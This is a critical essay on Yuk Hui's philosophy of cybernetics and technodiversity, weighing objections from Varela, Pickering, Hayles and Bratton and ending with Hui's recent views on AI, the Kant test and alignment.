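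Hui has good evidence for a common vocabulary, at least as an ambition. Wiener wanted cybernetics to unite the other disciplines, and ecologists did adopt its terms. But a common vocabulary need not do any harm. We can weigh everything on Earth in kilograms without denying that things differ in other ways.

The evidence for a single system is much weaker. Guimbal's turbine integrates one stretch of one river. Google, London and China are separate systems with rival interests. Hui also lists the planet, but he does not describe a system that governs it.

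There is also a technical reason for doubt. In *Cybernetics in Britain* (2024), the historian of science Andrew Pickering reports the psychiatrist Ross Ashby's result that the time a system needs to reach equilibrium increases exponentially with its number of possible states. For example, if 100 switches each have an even chance of landing in the right position, and all of them flip every second until all are right at once, they will take about 10³⁰ seconds on average. The universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. If each switch can stop as soon as it is right, they will finish within seconds. A system that adapts by trial and error therefore has to keep its parts fairly independent. This counts against a planet-wide system that adapts as one whole, though not against many separate systems that share an owner or a technical standard.

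Technodiversity is urgent only if alternatives are disappearing, and this is the claim Hui supports least. His one concrete case is the pesticide that replaced local ways of fighting insects. But a pesticide acts through a one-way chain of causes, with no feedback loop, and is sold everywhere in the same form, so it is a better example of the old mechanism than of cybernetics. Hui also mentions the anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan, who compared a group's techniques to a cell membrane, which admits some outside influences and resists others. To show that alternatives are disappearing, Hui would need cases in which such a membrane failed because of feedback.

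In the essay, Hui moves from the vocabulary to the disappearance of alternatives within a few lines. He first writes that cybernetic thinking "aims to absorb the other into itself", which describes an ambition, and then that its growing complexity "finally leads to an absolute totality", which is a prediction. He introduced the charge with a "maybe" ten pages earlier but omits it here.

*Machine and Sovereignty* partly fills the gap. Hui says there that a tendency to rationalization and the logic of accumulation drive technological systems. Accumulation could eliminate alternatives, since a large company can buy its competitors or undercut them. But then the market would explain much of what the essay attributes to the logic of cybernetics, and it would have the same effect if the company made clockwork.

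### Other kinds of cybernetics

Several writers have argued that cybernetics was never a single logic. In an article that Hui quotes in *Machine and Sovereignty*, the biologist Francisco Varela distinguished two traditions. He associated Wiener with autonomy and the capacity of living beings to create their own meaning, and the mathematician John von Neumann with exact rules and control. In the 1980s, Varela thought that von Neumann's tradition had won, and he wanted to develop Wiener's. An autonomous system in Varela's sense determines and maintains itself through its own internal regularities.

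Hui replies that the contrast between control and autonomy is a dualism of critique. In his view, Varela repeats the old opposition between mechanism and organism, and a system that becomes autonomous is only better at handling the unexpected. Hui says the conflict that matters now is between the autonomy of technological systems and human freedom.

The first part of this reply is weak. One can distinguish two ways of designing systems without being trapped in an opposition. Otherwise Hui could not recommend technodiversity, which requires distinguishing many ways. He also relies on a contrast of the same form when he sets human freedom against the autonomy of machines.

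The second part is much better. If the insurer's system began to set its own targets, it would become more autonomous without making its customers any freer. This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to liberate people by making machines autonomous. But in the passage Hui quotes, Varela attributes autonomy to living beings, and he could say that a system built to earn money for its owners does not qualify. A few pages later, Hui suggests that Wiener's cybernetics of autonomy may be worth returning to. He also says it would be "highly problematic" to condemn cybernetics for one particular use of it, which is hard to reconcile with the essay's claim that the logic of cybernetics ends in totality.

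Like Hui, the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, in *Detoxifying Cybernetics* (2024), rejects the idea, associated with Lovelock's Gaia, that the Earth is a single organism. In his introduction Hui also names her as a fellow critic of the enthusiasm for overcoming the opposition between machine and organism. Her proposal, "technosymbiosis", is more favourable to machines than his. Hayles defines cognition as the interpretation of information in contexts that connect it with meaning, and she thinks that both organisms and computers do this. Humans, other living things and computers form "cognitive assemblages", in which each has its own way of perceiving the world. Computers give people mental capacities, and people build, maintain and power computers.

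Hayles's assemblages are plural, which counts against reading them as totalizing. However, symbiosis is a risky model. Hayles takes it from the biologist Lynn Margulis, who showed that the mitochondria in our cells descend from a microbe that another microbe swallowed but did not digest. Both partners benefited, but the swallowed one was absorbed so completely that it can no longer live on its own. Mutual benefit also doesn't protect anyone outside the partnership. For example, a data centre and its users may both do well while the river that cools it gets warmer.

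Pickering's objection is the most damaging because he can point to actual machines and institutions. British cyberneticians, he says, assumed that the world is too complex for anyone to know fully, so by "control" they meant something like conversation. Musicolour, a light machine that Gordon Pask built in the 1950s, responded to a musician's playing but stopped when the playing became repetitive, so the musician had to try something new. Stafford Beer and Pask also hoped to use a pond to manage a factory, since a pond's ecosystem adapts to changes around it. They gave up in the early 1960s because they could not get ecosystems to respond to the factory.

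Pickering's most relevant example is another hydroelectric plant, the Glen Canyon Dam on the Colorado River, completed in 1963. The dam damaged the ecosystem downstream, and sandbanks began to disappear. In 1983, when the lake behind it was about to overflow, engineers released a large amount of water and found that this artificial flood rebuilt the sandbanks. The operators now stage such floods periodically and adjust each one based on the results of the last. The floods work best when they coincide with natural floods on two tributaries, which bring down fresh sediment.

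Here people used feedback to consider more than the power the river generates. Hui could say that the sandbanks have merely become another function in the system. But if ignoring the sandbanks is reduction and attending to them is absorption, nothing the operators do could count against the charge of totalization. A fairer criticism, suggested by Simondon's flower, is that the sandbanks erode between floods and so now depend on the operators much as the flower depends on its gardener.

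Pickering thinks his examples support Hui's cosmotechnics, because the same dam can serve a project of command or one of adaptation, depending on how people arrange and use it. If he is right, the danger lies in particular arrangements, and working by feedback does not by itself determine whether a machine totalizes.

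## Comparing places: technodiversity and planet-wide machine systems

If the same dam can serve opposite purposes, someone has to think of the other purpose, and Hui expects such ideas to come from particular places. His essay ends by proposing what he calls an ecology of machines.

### The pesticide and the beetle

An ecosystem depends on a diversity of species, including bacteria, so an ecology of machines would need a diversity of technologies. This is more than an analogy for Hui, who argues that without technodiversity, a "homogeneous rationality" will continue to eliminate species. His evidence is pesticides, which replaced local methods of pest control. A pesticide acts on an insect's chemistry and biology wherever the insect lives, but the effects differ between environments.

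Hui does not explain why the effects differ, but a simple model shows one possible reason. Suppose a spray kills insects of every species at a rate of 20 per cent a week. In one field, the pest has no predators and follows the logistic equation that Hutchinson used, with an uncrowded growth rate of 50 per cent a week. The spray reduces the pest population to 60 per cent of its former size. In another field, beetles keep the pest in check, and they normally die at a rate of 20 per cent a week. The spray doubles their death rate, so they need twice as many pests to maintain their numbers, and the average number of pests doubles. Something like this happened in California in the 1940s, when DDT killed the beetles that had protected citrus trees from a sap-sucking insect.

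The case shows that local conditions matter, but not that different cosmologies yield different technologies, because the farmers who own the two fields could share a cosmology. A technique that suits a place also doesn't have to originate there. An American entomologist, for example, had brought the Californian beetles from Australia in the 1880s.

### Climate, cosmology and Needham's question

Hui needs cosmology because he grounds technodiversity in cosmotechnics, for which he says different ways of knitting or dyeing would not be enough. He takes from Leroi-Gourhan a distinction between technical tendencies, which are nearly universal, and technical facts, which vary between civilizations. Hui's example of a tendency is the wheel, which is a poor example because the Incas ran an empire without wheeled transport. As Hui reads him, Leroi-Gourhan explained the variation in technical facts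 largely by material constraints, whereas Hui thinks it reflects cosmologies and moral constraints.

This contrast is too sharp, because Leroi-Gourhan attributes the many forms of the sabre to local fencing customs and aesthetic traditions as well as to materials and use, in a passage that Hui quotes in the notes to *Machine and Sovereignty*. But fencing customs are very different from a cosmic order. To support his own view, Hui would need cases in which the materials and the problem are the same but the cosmologies differ.

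He turns instead to the Japanese philosopher Tetsurō Watsuji, who wrote in the 1930s about *fûdo*, literally "wind and soil", and distinguished three types of climate. In Hui's summary, monsoon Asia has little seasonal change, which makes people easy-going, and in Southeast Asia food is so plentiful that nobody needs to work very hard. Scarcity in the deserts of the Middle East creates solidarity, so the Jewish people have remained united in the diaspora. In the meadows of Europe, regular seasons suggested that nature obeys laws and that science might master it. Watsuji also connected the clear skies of Greece with an emphasis on form, and the obscurity of Asia with hazy painting.

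These are stereotypes tied to climate, and the claims about climate are partly wrong. A monsoon is a seasonal wind, and growing rice by it is some of the hardest work in agriculture. Jewish communities held together for centuries in Poland, far from any desert. Climate also changes too slowly to explain much about technology. Japan had roughly the same climate in 1910 as in 1850, but by then it had acquired railways, steelworks and a modern navy. Watsuji denied that he was treating climate as an external cause. But the looser the connection to climate, the less it can support Hui's claim that climate gives rise to different technics.

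Joseph Needham asked why modern science and technology developed in Europe and not in China or India. Historians often respond by comparing levels of advancement, such as China's lead in papermaking in the second century. Hui thinks this misses Needham's point that China and Europe followed separate trajectories, shaped more by ways of thinking and forms of life than by material causes. This is a useful correction, because separate trajectories give no grounds for saying that China fell behind. But "forms of life" is a broad term. Needham himself gave much weight to institutions, such as a Chinese bureaucracy that kept merchants weak, and one can accept that explanation without mentioning cosmology. He also compared the sciences of different civilizations to rivers flowing into one ocean, which is close to the convergence that Hui wants to resist.

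Hui's first book, *On the Existence of Digital Objects* (2016), has a better example, which Norton (2022) retells in *Technology After Hegemony*. At a workshop of the W3C, the body that sets standards for the web, a European programmer proposed ordering all objects on the model of a family tree. Participants from China and Japan objected that their languages have multiple characters for relatives on the father's and the mother's side. Everyone had the same computers and the same problem, yet a cultural difference did affect what counted as a good design. However, the obvious remedy is to add categories to the common standard, which would hardly amount to a different technology.

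### Locality without nationalism

Norton reviews *Art and Cosmotechnics*, in which Hui contrasts a tragic West, drawn to discontinuity, with a Chinese tradition that emphasizes harmony. Norton asks how the project can avoid "new forms of cultural essentialism", the belief that each culture has a fixed nature that explains what its members think and do.

Hui gives a partial reply in the essay, where he says that locality does not necessarily mean ethnocentrism, nationalism or fascism. He wants people in many places to invent their own technological thought and future, not to retreat to tradition. He thinks reactionaries confuse locality with *Heimat*, the homeland they long for. In *On the Persistence of the Non-modern*, he also criticizes attempts to uncover national or regional "alternative modernities" and proposes giving non-modern knowledge a future instead.

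This answers the charge of nationalism, but a writer can despise nationalism and still treat "Chinese thought" as a single thing. When Hui asks in the essay about localities outside Europe, he names Japan, China and Brazil, each of which has more than a hundred million people with widely differing views. A river basin might be a better example of a locality. The Danube, which he discusses through Hölderlin's hymn, flows through ten countries, and the people along it face the same floods even when their beliefs about the cosmos differ.

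Adapting technology to a place does not guarantee a good result either. In his introduction to the anthology, Hui gives two examples of scientists who localized cybernetics to solve their own country's problems: Cybersyn, a project to manage the Chilean economy with computers, and birth control policy in China. He describes the one-child policy as implicitly an application of cybernetics, and few people would consider that policy a good result.

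### Three diversities

In *Machine and Sovereignty* Hui adds noodiversity, the diversity of local knowledge, including cosmologies, customs and values. He traces the scheme to his essay *For a Planetary Thinking* (2020), which appeared four months after "Machine and Ecology". According to *Machine and Sovereignty*, noodiversity depends on technodiversity because people maintain what they know through techniques. For instance, fishers may forget where salmon spawn if they switch to a method that doesn't require that knowledge. Local knowledge includes ways of living with other species, so both kinds of diversity contribute to biodiversity.

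Hui supports this with E. O. Wilson's remark that there could be an Ecuadorian biology and a Kenyan biology. But Wilson's reason was that evolutionary biologists combine special cases into global patterns. His Kenyan biologist studies different animals with the same theory, so the difference is again one of local conditions.

Another of Hui's examples counts against him. He writes that biodiversity increased sharply after the disasters at Krakatoa, Chernobyl and Fukushima, as plants and animals moved into abandoned places. Krakatoa was a volcanic eruption, so life there was recovering from almost nothing. If he is right, species can thrive where people use no technology. Hui replies that talking about biodiversity is only meaningful when we are looking for ways for humans and other species to coexist. That is a sensible aim, but limiting the discussion this way makes the connection between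 biodiversity and technodiversity partly a matter of definition.

In this chapter, Hui cites the essay, moves from an ecology of nature to an ecology of machines, and concludes that war might be "the triumph of the homogeneity of machines". However, differences between machines have not prevented war. European armies with machine guns conquered much of Africa from people who had none.

### Two futures for cybernetics

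The chapter begins with a 1914 speech by Henri Bergson. Bergson regarded machines as artificial organs and argued that industry had suddenly enlarged humanity's body while its soul stayed the same size. Hui adopts this as an explanation of war and asks where cybernetics is now taking the enlarged body.

*Machine and Sovereignty* describes two paths. On the first, networks of AI systems perfect the nation-state by taking over its administration and planning from civil servants. The second leads to a "digital earth", a planet-wide technical system that outgrows states and reduces each to one administrative power among others. Hui thinks the paths conflict, and that nationalism has so far made the digital earth look impractical.

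Hui has reservations about the digital earth because he associates it with the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. Teilhard described a "noosphere", a layer of thought that covers the Earth and converges toward a "superbrain". Hui objects that Teilhard ranked Western thought above Eastern thought because he identified the West with technological progress. He also sees the final convergence as a kind of apocalypse, and he wants technologies to diverge instead. A defender of Teilhard might say that a brain preserves differences because it needs specialized parts, but Hui fears that it would preserve only the differences useful to it.

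Hui would not be satisfied with a contest between several great powers either. Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party, proposed dividing the world into *Großräume*, or great spaces, and the Russian nationalist Alexander Dugin has adopted the idea. Hui calls a multipolar world an "intuitive solution" but suspects that it is merely an ideology, and he says that a *Großraum* is still an enlarged state. One of his notes gives the example of a phone that Huawei released in September 2023. Chinese citizens celebrated it as a breakthrough against American sanctions on microchips, and Hui expected that the United States might tighten the sanctions. Both powers were fighting over the same kind of chip. Hui's planetary thinking would have to get beyond such competition, which does not produce new ways of doing things even though it adds centres of power.

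Hui's most persuasive point about planet-wide systems comes from a 1960 article by Wiener, who warned that learning machines work much faster than people and that the two "do not gear together without serious difficulties". Hui concludes that human abilities and institutions become obsolete and that planners have to think much further ahead, perhaps by fifty years, which he doubts anyone can do.

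A court may need a year to decide whether one automated decision was lawful, and by then the system has made millions more. Sometimes people can slow the machine down instead of predicting what it will do, as stock exchanges do when they halt trading after a sudden fall in prices. But technodiversity alone would not help, because local systems could still make decisions faster than local courts could review them.

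In *Yuk Hui, ‘Machine and Sovereignty’*, a review of Hui's book, Tan asks why Hui's own recursive thinking should not also be totalizing. Hui imagines localities as fragments that join into an organic whole without losing their differences. A delivery company that adjusts its app to each city's language, food and holidays could describe itself the same way. Tan finds no definitive answer in the book.

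Hui's distinction between adapting to an environment and adopting it may begin to answer this question. Users of large platforms must adapt to each new interface, but Hui wants communities to create digital environments they can use for their own ends. On this view, what matters is who sets the goal, which his definition of recursion does not specify. In the delivery example, the company sets the goal of maximizing deliveries, though it consults each city about everything else.

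### Bratton's case for planetary computation

Benjamin Bratton, a theorist of design and computation, is much more favourable to planet-wide systems. In *Planetary Sapience*, he imagines a film of the Earth's entire history. In the film's last moments, the planet grows a crust of satellites and cables, which he calls planetary-scale computation. He argues that we know about climate change only because this apparatus measures and models the planet. He admits that its main commercial purpose is to predict what individuals will do, and he wants to redirect it towards ecological processes. Since people caused climate change, he thinks the response must be equally artificial, a deliberate "terraforming" of the Earth.

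Bratton criticizes cosmotechnics by name in an introduction to the journal *Antikythera*, which Long Now republished. He objects to the idea that civilizations have essential "ways of being technological", one Western and one Chinese. He also attributes the worldwide similarity of computer systems to "artificial convergent evolution" rather than the dominance of one culture. By contrast, Hui (2017), in *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics*, describes globalization until then as the largely one-sided spread of a regional worldview across the globe.

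In biology, convergent evolution means that separate lineages independently arrive at a similar solution, as octopuses and vertebrates did with the eye. Computer networks don't fit this description, because China did not invent the internet independently. This supports Hui's account of how the similarity arose. But a technology can also spread because people find it useful. Paper spread from China to Baghdad and Italy for this reason, and papermakers there did not have to adopt a Chinese cosmology to make it.

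Hui and Bratton agree more than Bratton's tone suggests. Bratton describes rival "hemispherical stacks", computer systems built around American or Chinese platforms, and says that the blocs rely on similar structures, which is what worries Hui about a multipolar world. They disagree about the remedy, because Bratton thinks that people with separate pasts now face "conjoined futures" and must coordinate.

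Climate science, Bratton's best example, does not require uniformity. Dozens of research groups run their own climate models, and scientists compare the results to see where the models are uncertain. This is a kind of technodiversity, although it comes from different programmers rather than different cosmologies. Responses to climate change can also vary by place. The Dutch raise their dykes, and some farmers in Bangladesh grow vegetables on floating beds. But carbon dioxide mixes throughout the atmosphere, so Bratton is right that emissions need a common limit, whatever people do locally.

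### Can a locality renounce a technology?

Hui himself raises a serious objection to technodiversity. A locality that does without certain technologies, especially military ones, may fall to a neighbour that has them. His example is the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government of 1871, which the French army destroyed with Prussian help.

In *Machine and Sovereignty*, he answers that if everyone reasons this way, the only future we can imagine is self-destruction. People can adopt technologies, he says, so they should also be able to renounce some. He appeals to Immanuel Kant's hope that trade would make countries depend on each other and restrain themselves.

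This is a good reason for everyone to disarm together, but the objection was about a locality that disarms alone. Suppose two neighbours would both be better off if neither had a weapon, but each is safer with one whatever the other does. Warning them that the arms race will end in disaster does not change what is safest for either. They need an agreement and a way to check that both keep it. Trade may help, but Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

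### Hui on AI since ChatGPT

Hui's view of AI has shifted since the essay. In June 2023, *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines* (Hui, 2023) defended the new chatbots against critics who called them pattern matchers. Hui argued that the chatbots did more than match patterns, and that the critics had an eighteenth-century machine in mind. He also wrote that machines still needed people to tell them which answers were right, and that the technological singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, remained a myth "so far". Both claims were about AI at that time, and in many areas of mathematics and programming, developers can now train models on answers that a computer checks. Hui proposed that people stop thinking of machines as imitation humans and use them to support the three diversities, rather than suspend the development of AI.

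In the same essay Hui discussed the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's distinction between reckoning, which machines can do, and judgment, which they can't, and questioned how long it would hold. He suggested that people had perhaps wasted too much effort on distinguishing humans from machines. The following year, in *Machine and Sovereignty*, he described a foreseeable future in which machines capable of moral judgments would run the state without guardians.

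In his latest book, *Kant Machine* (2026), Hui proposes a "Kant test" to follow the Turing test, according to Roome (2026) in *Book Review*. A machine would pass only if it could give itself moral laws, not if it imitated a moral conversation. Hui also argues that platforms could not compute a lasting peace, because no algorithm can settle a conflict between universal principles.

Hui repeated the main points in a magazine interview in July 2026, which Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui* (2026) summarizes. He cited Jorge Luis Borges's story of Funes, who forgets nothing and so cannot generalize, to argue against the idea that larger datasets automatically produce more knowledgeable machines. The comparison is misleading because a large language model is usually much smaller than the data it learns from, so it cannot store everything, and current models solve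 problems whose solutions are not in the data.

Hui also said in the interview that alignment, the effort to make AI follow human norms, is the wrong question. He argued that norms differ between and within cultures, and that a machine always follows rules imposed by someone else, so by definition it cannot have moral autonomy. If this is true by definition, nothing a machine does could count against it, and we can learn little from it about what machines will be able to do. It also does not make alignment the wrong question. A weapon that can never be a moral agent can still select the wrong target, so the rules it follows matter. Hui's conclusion that people should not hand over such decisions at all is a separate, more practical claim.

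Roome objects that moral reasoning in *Kant Machine* takes place almost entirely inside one rational mind, whereas people develop judgment slowly and with others. This criticism is awkward for Hui, who emphasizes locality, because Kant thought the moral law was the same for every rational being, wherever it lived.
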